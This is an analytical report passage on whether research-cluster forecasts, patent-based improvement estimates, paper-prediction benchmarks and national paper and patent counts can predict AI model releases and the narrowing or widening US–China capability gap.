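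Even if every forecast on that list had been correct, the list would have been of limited use for forecasting models. The main advance in language between 2018 and 2021 was that OpenAI trained much larger transformers, GPT-2 and then GPT-3. Word embedding and few-shot learning were both relevant, and the GPT-3 paper is titled "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners". A reader of the list could perhaps have guessed that language systems would improve, but nothing on it pointed to model size as the cause. Alphabet, Google's parent company, led the few-shot cluster, whereas OpenAI built GPT-3.

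The Chinese institutions on the list were also a poor guide to who would later build frontier models. Tsinghua University led in word embedding and convolutional networks, and Zhipu AI later came out of Tsinghua. But the list ranked Xi'an Jiaotong University first in fault diagnosis and a university in Dalian first in "deep computational models", and neither has become known for a frontier model.

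### CSET's forecasts in use

CSET uses the method in its Map of Science, a public website where users can browse research clusters and see which are forecast to grow. In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) adapted the method by combining four databases, including CNKI, to bring in research in Chinese. They applied Klavans and colleagues' original weights to 55,975 clusters with at least 20 recent papers and flagged the 2,000 with the highest scores.

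This test comes closest to covering Chinese research, and it fell short of the FUSE threshold. For three periods between 2014 and 2019, the average index was 17% for all clusters and 19% for AI clusters. Rahkovsky and colleagues attribute the shortfall to sparse citation data. They could match only about half of the non-Chinese references in CNKI articles to a known paper, compared with about 75% in Web of Science. They also rebuilt the clusters from snapshots of each period, which should have let in less information from later years and may explain some of the difference from the earlier results.

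The clustering algorithm is partly random, so the researchers ran it nine times for each period. The index for all clusters barely changed, but for AI it ranged from 8% to 43%. An analyst could therefore have concluded that AI research was almost unpredictable or that it was easier to forecast than storms, depending on how the algorithm grouped the same papers.

In October 2020, Rahkovsky and colleagues ran a forecast for May 2020 to May 2023 that flagged 161 of 600 AI clusters. Nearly half were in computer vision and about 12% in language. The top five in language included text completion and neural conversation models, but these are weaker predictions of the chatbots that followed than they sound. OpenAI had published GPT-3 by the end of May 2020, months before the forecast was run. The forecast period also ended six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off a wave of research.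 If these clusters surged, a model release may have caused the growth, yet the forecast would still count as correct.

Authors in China wrote 35% of the papers on neural conversation models, and authors in the United States wrote 26%. Anyone who used those shares to predict which country would produce the first popular chatbot would have chosen China, but it came from the United States.

#### Ten per cent precision

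The model did worse in use than in tests. In *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which runs the Map, explains why it replaced the model. Over time, only about 10% of the flagged clusters went on to extreme growth. The index can't exceed precision, so it was at most about 10% too, compared with 17% in the tests on earlier years. ETO gives no reason for the decline. The pandemic's disruption of publishing may have contributed, as may the model's weights, which came from a different database and an earlier period.

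Whether a precision of 10% is useful depends on the base rate, the share of all clusters with extreme growth. ETO puts that share at under 9%, and if that applied to the clusters the old model covered, its predictions were hardly better than picking clusters at random. But ETO doesn't say that the two percentages cover the same clusters. The 9% describes the data used to develop the new model, with forecast years from 2015 to 2022. ETO's *Documentation* for the Map states that the old model made predictions only for clusters with at least 20 articles from the past 12 months. ETO's *Documentation* for the clusters states that CSET rebuilt them in December 2025, using similar wording as well as citations, and that they can't be tracked back through time. In the larger clusters of Klavans and colleagues, the base rate for 2014 was about 4% or 5%, depending on the version. At that rate, a precision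 of 10% would be about twice as good as chance.

In either case, an analyst would have had to sort through many false alarms. According to CSET, one run of the old model flagged 4,187 clusters, 597 of which had more than 10% AI papers. If the model was as precise in AI as elsewhere, about 60 of those 597 were flagged correctly, and the analyst could not tell which.

ETO's new model is a neural network that predicts whether a cluster will surge over the next three years. It uses 141 features of each cluster, including past publication counts, the cluster's age, the number of countries that collaborate in it, and the proportions of preprints and review articles. ETO trained the network on 80% of the clusters and tested it on the other 20%. Because surges are rare, ETO repeated the surging clusters in the training data so that the network could not do well by always predicting no surge.

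ETO considered trimming the old formula to its statistically significant terms, which would have kept the forecasts easy to explain, but it found "huge gains in predictive power" with the network. Those gains need to be confirmed on future data. ETO divided the data by cluster and not by year, so it trained and tested the network on the same years. If many AI topics grew quickly after 2019, the network could learn this from the training clusters and apply it to similar test clusters, which a forecaster in 2019 could not have done. If ETO used the current clusters, the leakage described by Klavans and colleagues also applies, because every forecast year in the data came before December 2025.

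The network now uses data up to the end of 2025 to make forecasts for 2026 to 2028. It has flagged clusters on vision-language models for controlling robots and on AI agents in space exploration. Nobody can score these forecasts properly before 2029. The Map's current sources leave out papers that appeared only in China-based journals, so the new forecasts may be less informative about Chinese research than those from the version that included CNKI.

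More complex methods don't always help. Cauthen, Hale and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on only 22 technologies to tell emerging ones from growing ones by their publication counts. Its accuracy was as low as 58.3%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common classes.

Two of CSET's own researchers, Probasco and Schoeberl (2024), use the clusters more cautiously, writing in *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* that "data alone cannot predict scientific revolutions". They started with 34,387 clusters containing papers linked to the US Department of Defense, used growth and citations to cut these to a list short enough for one meeting, and asked AI researchers to judge which ones mattered. A forecast with many false alarms can still save experts time when used in this way, although its success then depends on the experts.

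### Improvement rates from patents

In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (2020), Giorgio Triulzi, Jeff Alstott and Christopher Magee used patents to estimate how fast a technology improves, which is closer to capability. They began with 30 technologies for which others had measured performance, such as the energy a battery stores or the computation a dollar buys, over many years. They then looked for features of each technology's patents that could be used to reproduce the measured rates.

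The best predictor was centrality, which measures how often a patent lies on the chains of citations that connect older inventions to newer ones. Patents collect citations for reasons unrelated to progress, such as their age and field, so Triulzi and his co-authors compared each patent with randomly rewired versions of the citation network. They then averaged the result over all patents in the technology. If K is the yearly rate of improvement and X the average centrality, the relationship has the form

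ln K = a + bX

where a and b come from the 30 known cases. Because of the logarithm, each equal step in centrality multiplies the predicted rate by the same factor. A possible explanation is that technologies improve faster when they can draw on advances in many other fields, and that their patents then occupy central positions.

The estimates correlated strongly with the measured rates. But the sample had only 30 technologies, and for fast-moving fields an error in the logarithm becomes a large error in the rate. The method also estimates an average over a long period, so it can't be used to predict when improvements will come. A technology that improves by 40% a year on average might stand still for two years and then double.

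In *Technological improvement rate predictions for all technologies* (2021), Anuraag Singh, Triulzi and Magee extended the method to nearly all technologies in the US patent system. They divided patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into 1,757 domains and estimated how fast each was improving. For over 80% of the domains, the estimate was below 25% a year. The lowest was about 2%, for mechanical skin treatments such as hair removal, and the highest was more than 200%, for a group of systems for exchanging information over networks. Few of these estimates can be checked, because direct measurements exist for only a few domains. The highest estimates are particularly doubtful, since none of the technologies used to fit the formula improved nearly that fast.

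Neither study used Chinese patents. Some Chinese companies appear in the data because they also file in the United States, but a separate estimate for Chinese filings would require refitting the model, partly because Chinese patent records contain fewer citations. The patents also end in 2015, two years before the transformer, so the studies contain no estimate for modern language models. No one seems to have published a comparison of a centrality estimate with language-model scores. Such a comparison would be difficult because developers patent few of their training methods, and much of the improvement has come from larger training runs, which patent citations don't reflect.

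The method is more promising for chips, which companies patent more readily. People can measure chip performance in consistent units over decades, and changes in its average rate of improvement matter to anyone planning years ahead. But the method estimates progress in a technology as a whole, so it would produce the same estimate for two chipmakers in the same domain even if only one could get its processor into production.

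### Forecasting individual papers

With language models, researchers can attempt more detailed forecasts. Earlier work mostly predicted how much attention research would receive. Gu and Krenn (2024), for example, trained a neural network to identify pairs of scientific concepts that nobody had studied together and that would lead to highly cited papers. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems can predict the contents of future papers, using about 98,000 AI preprints from October 2023 to September 2025. Systems may learn from the first year and must predict papers from the second. Splitting the data by time avoids a weakness in the test of CSET's new network.

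In the most ambitious task, a system receives the earlier papers that most influenced a future paper and has to write that paper's title and abstract. Another language model grades how close the idea is to the real one, from 1 to 10. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 5.64, and a version that could search the earlier literature scored 5.86. Submitting one of the influential papers instead scored 4.31, only 1.3 to 1.6 points lower. The systems also had an advantage over real forecasters, who don't know which papers a future paper will build on.

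When Ajith and colleagues removed that help and asked systems to predict which earlier work a given team would use next, the best systems reached an R-precision of just 6% or 7%. R-precision is the share of the correct answers a system finds when it may make only as many guesses as there are correct answers. The best systems did better at predicting who would work with whom, at 34%, partly because people tend to write with their previous co-authors.

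Two of the tasks concern whole topics and so resemble the cluster forecasts. For 202 AI topics, the best method used the past citation records of the authors active in each topic, and it explained 17% of the variation in how the topics' shares of papers changed from one year to the next. A method that added up citations to the papers themselves had a higher correlation with the real changes (0.61) and could roughly rank the topics by growth, but its estimates of the size of the changes were so far off that predicting the same change for every topic would have produced smaller errors.

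Ajith and colleagues also had their systems generate a year of imaginary research, in which new papers could build on earlier generated ones. The generated papers were less varied than real papers from the same period and became more similar to one another over the simulated year. This suggests that such systems may be poor at anticipating surprises, although the newest models in the study date from late 2025 and stronger ones have come out since.

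In the second year of the data, DeepSeek released V3 and R1, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2. None of the seven tasks involves predicting model releases, and the data omit authors' institutions, so the current benchmark couldn't be used to predict which company would release a model.

### The missing test on model releases

These studies all measure success by outcomes that are easy to count in large numbers:

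| Study | What it forecasts | How far ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klavans and colleagues | Whether a research cluster's share of papers grows by 8% a year | 3 years | Index above 25% in most years, without small clusters |
| Rahkovsky and colleagues | The same, with Chinese-language papers | 3 years | Index of 17%, or 19% for AI |
| Singh, Triulzi and Magee | The average yearly improvement of a technology | No fixed period | Formula fitted to 30 measured technologies |
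| Ajith and colleagues | Features of single papers, and changes in topic shares | Up to a year | At most 17% of the variation in topic shares explained |

No published test appears to have covered forecasts of AI model releases or of changes in capability scores. The cluster method's success in computing is therefore evidence that research activity is somewhat predictable, but only indirect evidence about models. To predict models from research activity, a forecaster would need to know how often a growing topic leads to a better model, how long that takes and which company gets there first, and none of these studies estimates those things.

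The time scale is also a problem. Klavans and colleagues advise against using such methods to forecast less than two years ahead, because papers take time to appear and enter databases. They think three to four years is the best range, but a Chinese laboratory may release several generations of models in three years. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 within a month of each other.

A direct test would need a dated list of model releases, a rule for which ones counted as capability shifts, alarms based only on what was public at the time, and a record of the laboratories and months in which nothing happened. Such a test is possible, but there are few events to learn from. Suppose a researcher followed eight Chinese developers for three years and divided the time into quarters, giving 96 cases. If 20 of them contained a capability shift, the base rate would be 21%. An indicator that raised 30 alarms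 and was right ten times would have a higher precision, 33%. With so few alarms, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 51%, which includes the base rate, so the indicator might be no better than chance.

Klavans and colleagues could draw on more than a million forecasts, whereas a study of frontier models will have far fewer for many years. Counting smaller releases would provide more cases, but the study would then be testing whether papers predict minor updates. Researchers could also include developers in other countries, but companies differ in what they publish, so an indicator that works for Google might fail for Moonshot AI.

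## National paper counts compared with model performance

Without a direct test of whether research activity predicts model releases, many analysts compare countries. They note that China's share of the world's AI research has grown and that Chinese models have come closer to American ones in performance, and conclude that the research was an early sign of the models' improvement. This conclusion holds only if both trends are measured accurately and the growth in research came first.

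### Shares of papers, citations and the most-cited work

Researchers published about 258,000 AI papers in English in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2013. Stanford HAI credits China with 17.8% of them, Europe with 11.1%, India with 7.6% and the United States with 7.3%. Chinese papers received 20.6% of all AI citations in 2024, European papers 19.5% and American papers 12.6%. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers gives about 1.2 for China and 1.7 for the United States, so the average American paper receives more citations than the average Chinese one.

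The United States also leads in the 100 most-cited papers of each year, but its lead over China shrank from 31 papers in 2021 to 5 in 2024. A paper with authors in both countries counts once for each, so the national totals add up to more than 100.

Stanford HAI attributes 19 of the top hundred papers of 2022 to industry alone, but only 6 of those of 2024. It counts joint work with universities separately. American companies remain prominent on the 2024 list, where Google tied with Stanford University for the most papers, with seven, and Microsoft had five. Stanford HAI's chart of the organisations with the most papers includes two Chinese companies, Tencent and Baidu, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI or Zhipu AI. The most-cited Chinese papers, like AI papers in general, therefore come mostly from outside the companies that build the leading models.

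### The gap between the best models

In May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points on Arena, where visitors vote between two answers, and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). With a gap that large, voters would prefer GPT-4 in about 85% of the comparisons that produce a winner. By February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 had 1,400 points, five fewer than the leading American model, OpenAI's o1. The gap then grew to 39 points by March 2026, although Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) still describes it as "effectively closed".

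Stanford HAI also expresses the 39 points as 2.7%, which is fairly meaningless because only differences between scores matter on Arena's scale. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the scores would predict the same votes, but the percentage would fall to 1.6%.

Epoch AI measures how long Chinese developers take to match an American score on its capabilities index. Since 2023, the lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14, and every model at the frontier has come from the United States. The gap in index points grew in late 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July, about two points behind xAI's Grok 4, a difference within the margin of error. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December, after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.0.

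The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Using a statistical model like Epoch's, CAISI (2026) placed V4 about eight months behind the frontier, with performance close to GPT-5's. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 scored 96% or 97% on competition mathematics, about as well as the American models. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen, so the unpublished tests are probably a better guide to capability. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, but it chose its benchmarks before it had the results.

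Later in 2026 the gap seemed to narrow and then widen again. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 10% to 15% over the preceding year, 9% in May and 6% in June. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on Artificial Analysis's benchmark index. It had fallen to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

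*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October. In late November, the best American model on Artificial Analysis's index scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which is 28% lower. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which slightly disadvantaged Chinese models. Even so, a forecaster in 2024 predicting "the gap" two years ahead would have needed to specify the test and the month.

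A lag in months is also an imperfect measure, because the gap in capability can grow while the lag stays the same. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every seven months, a model eight months behind can complete tasks a bit less than half as long. If that length doubles every four months, a model with the same lag can complete tasks only a quarter as long.

### The two records side by side

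| Year | Chinese papers in the top 100 | American papers in the top 100 | American lead on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 33 | 64 | Arena did not exist |
| 2022 | 34 | 58 | Arena did not exist |
| 2023 | 34 | 50 | Over 300 points (May) |
| 2024 | 41 | 46 | No figure in the report |
| 2025 | Not yet available | Not yet available | 5 points (February) |
| 2026 | Not yet available | Not yet available | 39 points (March) |

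China's number of top papers hardly changed between 2021 and 2023, increasing by one, while the American number fell from 64 to 50. A leading indicator of R1 should have risen in those years. China's one large increase was in the papers of 2024, but Stanford HAI published that figure in April 2026, more than a year after R1 came out.

Comparing more regions makes the link look even weaker. Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, chosen for reasons such as record performance or historical importance, and Stanford HAI counts them by region.

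| | Share of AI papers, 2024 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 17.8% | 30 |
| Europe | 11.1% | 2 |
| India | 7.6% | Not on the chart |
| United States | 7.3% | 50 |

Stanford HAI's web summary gives higher totals, 59 for the United States and 35 for China, but the ratio is almost the same. Using paper counts to predict how the four regions would rank by models would have put the United States last. Europe and India publish plenty of AI research but don't produce many leading models, so other factors must matter a great deal, and money and computing power are the obvious candidates.

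### ASPI's claim that DeepSeek was foreseeable

In January 2025, shortly after R1 came out, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, argued in *Could've seen it coming* that the advance had been foreseeable from its own data. The data come from ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker, which covers 64 technologies. For each one, ASPI takes the 10% of papers with the most citations and works out what share each country's institutions wrote.

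Chinese institutions wrote 36.5% of these papers in machine learning between 2019 and 2023, compared with 15.4% for American institutions. According to ASPI, China's yearly share first passed that of the United States in 2017. In natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, the United States was still slightly ahead, with 24.8% to China's 24.1%. Paper counts were therefore a weaker signal of Chinese capability in natural language processing, even though that field is closer to R1, which is a language model.

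Depending on which papers an analyst counts, China overtook the United States in 2017, was expected to do so in 2023, or was still behind in 2024. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that China was ahead in the number of AI papers but behind on measures of quality. It cites a 2021 forecast that China would take the lead in the top 1% of AI papers in 2023. In Stanford HAI's still narrower list of 100 papers, the United States was ahead in 2024.

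A country's score on ASPI's measure also rises with the number of papers it publishes. Suppose one country publishes 40,000 papers, of which 8% reach the top tenth, and another publishes 15,000, of which 18% do. The first country leads by 3,200 top papers to 2,700, although a paper from the second is more than twice as likely to reach the top tenth. Min and colleagues correct for this by dividing the number of top papers a country has by the number it would have if its papers were average. In their example, an average country with 80,000 papers would have 16,000 in the top fifth, so a country with 8,000 scores 0.5.

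If ASPI's figures are right, they give some support to the forecast that an advance would come, because a country with that much good research has people who could build a strong model. But by 2024, most forecasters would have expected strong Chinese models without looking at citations, because China already ranked second in notable models and its government had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

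ASPI's tracker was a poor guide to which company would build the model. ASPI ranked Tsinghua University second in machine learning and notes that several of DeepSeek's key researchers studied there. But Tsinghua's graduates and staff also founded Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Baichuan, and someone reading the ranking would have had more reason to pick one of those companies than DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. In natural language processing, ASPI ranked Google first.

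A country's share of machine learning papers was even less informative about technique. The category covers nearly every method in modern AI, so the share doesn't show how much of the work used reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the method behind R1.

A signal that appeared in 2017 preceded R1 by more than seven years. Someone who relied on it to predict every January from 2018 that a Chinese company would nearly match the best American model that year would probably have been wrong seven times before being right in 2025. The signal was still present in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and Chinese companies had to catch up, and during the longest lag that Epoch AI has recorded, which was 14 months.

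ASPI launched the tracker in early 2023 and published its two-decade series in August 2024, so a reader who relied on that series had about five months' notice of R1, not seven years. Other analysts could have calculated the crossover earlier, but they would have had to choose this measure over others that showed the United States ahead.

ASPI's best reply is that it never claimed to forecast a product. It calls highly cited research a "leading indicator of scientific innovation right at the beginning of the lifecycle" and says that a country must still turn its research into commercial success. On this reading, the tracker shows where advances are possible, which is a reasonable use. It would have been useful in 2023 to an American official who believed that Chinese laboratories could only copy.

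The reply makes the claim harder to refute but weaker. If ASPI sets no limit on how long the rest of the life cycle may take, almost any outcome would fit the claim, including R1's release in 2019 or 2031. The life cycle is also unreliable, since only one of the three technologies that Järvenpää and colleagues examined went through its stages in the expected order.

ASPI mentions solar cells, electric vehicles and smartphones as other industries in which Chinese companies challenged Western leaders, but those outcomes were already known. By its count, China leads in 57 of the 64 technologies (89%), which is of little help to an official who wants to know where the next surprise will come from. To test the tracker as an indicator, one would have to follow all 64 for a fixed number of years and see whether the 57 produced comparable advances more often than the other seven.

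### ITIF's judgement before R1

ASPI made its argument after R1's release. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published *How Innovative Is China in AI?* in August 2024, five months before the release. ITIF judged it "only a matter of time" before China caught up with or overtook the United States. It based this on interviews, a discussion with experts, studies of two companies, and data on papers, patents, talent and infrastructure.

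ITIF was right about the direction. It also expected American export controls to have limited effect and noted how quickly Chinese open models were gaining users. Some experts told ITIF that Zhipu AI was the likely frontrunner, and the company later built one of the strongest Chinese models, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026.

ITIF listed Zhipu AI, Baichuan, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and 01.AI as the five start-ups at the centre of the Chinese industry. DeepSeek played only a small part in ITIF's account, appearing as a newcomer to SuperCLUE, a test of how well models handle Chinese. In June 2024 DeepSeek's V2 model scored 76, level with models from Zhipu AI and SenseTime but behind Alibaba's Qwen2 at 77 and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 81. By early 2025, 01.AI had stopped training the largest models and Baichuan was turning to medical AI.

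ITIF's evidence that China was catching up came more from tests of models than from papers. On SuperCLUE, the gap between the best American and the best Chinese model shrank from six points in April 2024 to four in June. China had published roughly 12,450 papers on generative AI by 2023 and the United States roughly 12,030, but only one of the ten organisations with the most-cited work in that field was Chinese, while five were American. Someone who relied on citations rather than SuperCLUE would have been more confident than ITIF that the American lead would last.

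ITIF's forecast had no date, and it also allowed for China overtaking the United States, which had not happened on Epoch AI's index by the end of 2025. Export controls have perhaps had more effect than ITIF expected. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu AI postponed releases in 2026 because it had lost access to advanced chips. Still, ITIF wrote its forecast in advance, which makes it better evidence of foresight than any account from January 2025.

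### Errors in the counts

National shares look precise, but several errors distort them, not all in the same direction.

Researchers everywhere cite colleagues in their own country more than the country's size would explain. Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay measured this home bias in *Paper Tiger? Chinese Science and Home Bias in Citations* (2024) and found that it was strongest in China in nearly every field they studied. After they corrected for it, China ranked fourth in the world for citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. Uncorrected counts therefore make China look stronger. This matters particularly for a measure like ASPI's, because the top tenth of papers by citations has a fixed number of places, and each paper that enters with the help of extra domestic citations pushes another one out.

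That correction is for science as a whole. It may be smaller in AI, because researchers in all countries read the same preprints. Foreign scientists may also cite Chinese work less than it deserves. In an earlier study of leading chemists, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay found that American researchers cited Chinese articles 28% less than other articles of similar quality. Removing all domestic citations would therefore make China look weaker than it is.

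Paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers or places on the author list, also inflate China's total, but the effect is small. *Nature* counted nearly 14,000 retraction notices in 2023 and found a Chinese co-author in about three-quarters of them. Many came from journals of the publisher Hindawi, including one called *Computational Intelligence and Neuroscience*. Over two decades, though, journals retracted only a little over 0.2% of Chinese papers. Many fakes escape detection, and an analysis for *Nature* estimated that 1.5% to 2% of all papers from 2022 closely resembled paper-mill products. Even if 10% of China's AI papers were fake and no other country had any, removing them would lower China's share only from 17.8% to about 16.3%, still more than twice the American share.

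The definition of an AI paper makes a much bigger difference. Stanford HAI uses software to assign topics to papers based on their titles and abstracts, and classifies 40.9% of computer science papers as AI. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counts only papers from 13 leading conferences. It includes 106,622 papers from 2000 to 2024, less than half the number Stanford HAI counts for 2024 alone.

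China's lead in AI papers is larger when AI is defined broadly. Stanford HAI credits China with more than twice as many AI papers as the United States, but in ITIF's figures for generative AI alone, China led by only about 3%. ASPI's data show a similar pattern, with a large Chinese lead in machine learning and none in language. The databases and years differ, so these leads aren't exactly comparable, but an analyst interested in language models would reach quite different conclusions from the narrow counts than from the broad ones.

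Part of the reason is that broad counts mix frontier research with routine applications. A paper that uses an existing network to find cracks in bridges counts as much as one that introduces a better way to train models. About 34,000 of the papers from 2024, or 13%, dealt with generative AI, and many of those must have applied existing models too. Routine papers may be useful, and they show that many people can work with AI, but they have little to do with who will build the next frontier model.

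Leaving out papers in Chinese makes China look weaker, though it is uncertain by how much. If Chinese-language journals contained half as many AI papers as China publishes in English, including them would raise its share from 17.8% to nearly 25%. That would be a fairer count of Chinese research but probably a worse indicator of frontier models, because their developers mostly report in English.

Stanford HAI could not identify the country for 39.3% of the papers in 2024. If those papers came from the same countries as the rest, China's true share would be about 29% and the American share about 12%, and the ratio between them would not change. If one country's papers were more likely to be unidentified, the reported ratio could be too high or too low. The United States would match China only if its share of the unidentified papers exceeded China's by about 27 percentage points, which seems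 unlikely.

Forecasters look for changes in a leading indicator, so a constant error misleads them less than one that varies. Papers whose country is unknown are a problem because their share spiked in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, probably due to changes in the underlying records. That year the United States' share of papers fell by three percentage points, while its share of citations barely moved, from 13.0% to 12.6%. China's share of papers may also have been understated, since the previous edition of the index put it at 23.2% for 2023. An analyst comparing the two editions might have concluded that Chinese AI research was shrinking in the year before R1.

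### What a few yearly figures can establish

Even if the paper counts were perfect, there would be very few years of data to compare with model performance. Stanford HAI's series of top papers has four yearly values, and only 2023 and 2024 overlap with Arena's scores. With four pairs of observations, a correlation must be at least 0.95 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and with three pairs it must be at least 0.997. Collecting a convincing sample from yearly data on two countries will take decades.

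A high correlation wouldn't show that paper counts predict model performance either, because any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will correlate, even if they are unrelated. For example, China's exports of electric cars and the scores of its best language models both rose after 2020. A better test is whether an unusually large change in research comes before an unusually large change in model performance, but four yearly values give only three changes, which for China's top papers were +1, 0 and +7.

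Each country's results depend partly on what happens in the other. Even if nothing changes in China, its share of papers falls when other countries publish more, and the performance gap widens when an American company releases a better model. Chinese companies also learn from American research, and some may learn more directly from American models. In September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. If distillation does occur, it lets a company improve its model without doing research that would appear in a paper count.

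In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that people in Washington keep describing China as catching up, even though evaluations consistently show its models behind, because they conflate capability with other supposed Chinese advantages. Qian thinks many of these advantages are not critical to progress at the frontier. National paper counts measure something real about Chinese science, but readers can easily make the same mistake and take a lead in research for a lead in models.

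Researchers could enlarge the sample by including more countries, though judging from India and Europe, the relationship would probably be weak. Shorter intervals would also add observations, but monthly paper counts mostly reflect conference deadlines and indexing delays.

China's count of top papers rose from 34 to 41 in 2024. Someone who took that as a signal might have forecast that Chinese models would gain on American ones within two years. That forecast would have looked excellent in July 2026, when Kimi K3 ranked third in the world, but wrong by November, when the best Chinese model was 18 points behind.

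## Patent counts compared with the laboratories that build frontier models

Patents identify their owners, which a country's share of papers does not, so they might help forecasters predict who will build the next strong model. China's lead in patents is also much larger than its lead in papers. According to Stanford HAI, patent offices granted 131,121 AI patents in 2024, up from 3,866 in 2010. China's share rose from under 20% to 74.2% in about a decade, while the American share fell from 42.8% in 2015 to 12.1%.

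The exact Chinese total is slightly uncertain. Cheng's China Daily article *Report affirms China's AI rise* (2026) gives 97,206, while Stanford HAI's chart shows about 97,990. Differences in definition matter more. China's patent office, CNIPA, claims in *China Leads Global Core Digital Economy Patents in 2024* that China has 60% of the AI patents held worldwide. Tech Monitor, using data from the vendor GlobalData, puts China's share of the AI patent documents published in the year to May 2026 at 70%.

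China leads in AI patent counts, but American patents received 51.9% of all citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, compared with 29.8% for Chinese patents. Part of this gap exists because most Chinese AI patents are recent and have had less time to collect citations. Stanford HAI also followed patents for ten years after publication, which allows for age. It estimated that 44% of Chinese AI patents receive no citations, compared with 19% of American ones.

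### Picking out the AI patents

Neither the American nor the Chinese patent office has an official category for AI, so every total depends on someone's method of identifying AI patents. Researchers at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) built a widely used dataset by training a neural network on hand-labelled patents, with positive examples from eight fields of AI and negative examples from outside them. About 60% of the patents the network flagged were not AI patents (a precision of 40.5%), and it missed more than 60% of the actual AI patents (a recall of 37.5%).

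In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same labelled examples with a better model than the USPTO's original network. They took PatentSBERTa, a language model already trained on patent texts, and trained it further on 80% of the examples, separately for each field. On the other 20%, it reached a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 91.3%. It failed only in evolutionary computation, where it found none of the six positive examples, so they dropped that field. The USPTO has since updated its dataset but, according to Fang and colleagues, did not report test scores for the update.

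A poor classifier can get a total roughly right and still get the trend wrong. The share of patents it flags is

recall × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

The reported scores imply a false-alarm rate of about 6.7% for the USPTO's network and 0.7% for the new one. If the true share of AI patents doubled from 10% to 20%, and the error rates stayed the same, the two would show:

| True share | USPTO's original network | Fang and colleagues |
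|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 18.8% |

At 10%, the older network looks accurate because its misses and false alarms happen to cancel out, but it then shows the doubling as a rise of less than a third. It would also count more AI patents if companies increased only their filings of other kinds, because it would mislabel some of those as AI.

Changes in vocabulary can also distort trends in patent counts. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, a 2026 update on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), counts patent families, which are groups of filings for the same invention. Families about "autoregressive" models, which predict each word from the ones before it, rose from 126 in 2023 to 557 in 2025, while those about large language models, which are autoregressive by definition, rose from 881 to over 14,100. WIPO suspects that applicants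 switched to the newer term.

Precision may be lower in practice than the 97% measured in the test, because one in five test patents was a positive example, and patents in any single field of AI are much rarer than that. A patent also counts as AI if any of the seven remaining classifiers flags it, so their false positives add up. At the test's error rates, about 5% of non-AI patents would be counted by mistake. The real rate for Chinese patents must have been lower in 2014, when the classifiers flagged only 3% of them. Even if all of those were mistakes, a similar error rate could explain only a small part of the 20.5% flagged in 2023, so most of the growth is probably real.

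Fang and colleagues had no hand-labelled Chinese patents, so the classifiers' precision and recall for China are unknown. They applied the classifiers to English abstracts and claims, then checked that the flagged Chinese patents cited American AI patents and used words similar to theirs. This is reasonable evidence that the method works, but a Chinese invention with no American counterpart would look less like AI on both checks.

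### Who patents, and whose technology they cite

Fang and colleagues examined 7.7 million American patents granted from 1976 to 2023 and 5.4 million Chinese invention patents granted from 2010 to 2023, excluding utility models. They identified 876,668 American and 651,630 Chinese AI patents. China has granted more AI patents than the United States each year since 2020, with 183,302 in 2023 compared with 48,197. The Chinese figure is nearly twice Stanford HAI's count of Chinese AI patents for 2024.

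China's lead in AI patents mostly reflects its lead in patents of every kind, so the AI figures alone are not evidence of a special Chinese strength in AI. In 2023 China granted 3.8 times as many AI patents as the United States and 3.9 times as many patents overall. AI patents made up 20.5% of the Chinese total and 21.2% of the American total.

These counts are by patent office, not by the owner's nationality. Half of the ten largest owners of American AI patents are Japanese or South Korean, including Canon and Samsung. In China, Microsoft, IBM and Google are among the ten largest owners of patents on language processing.

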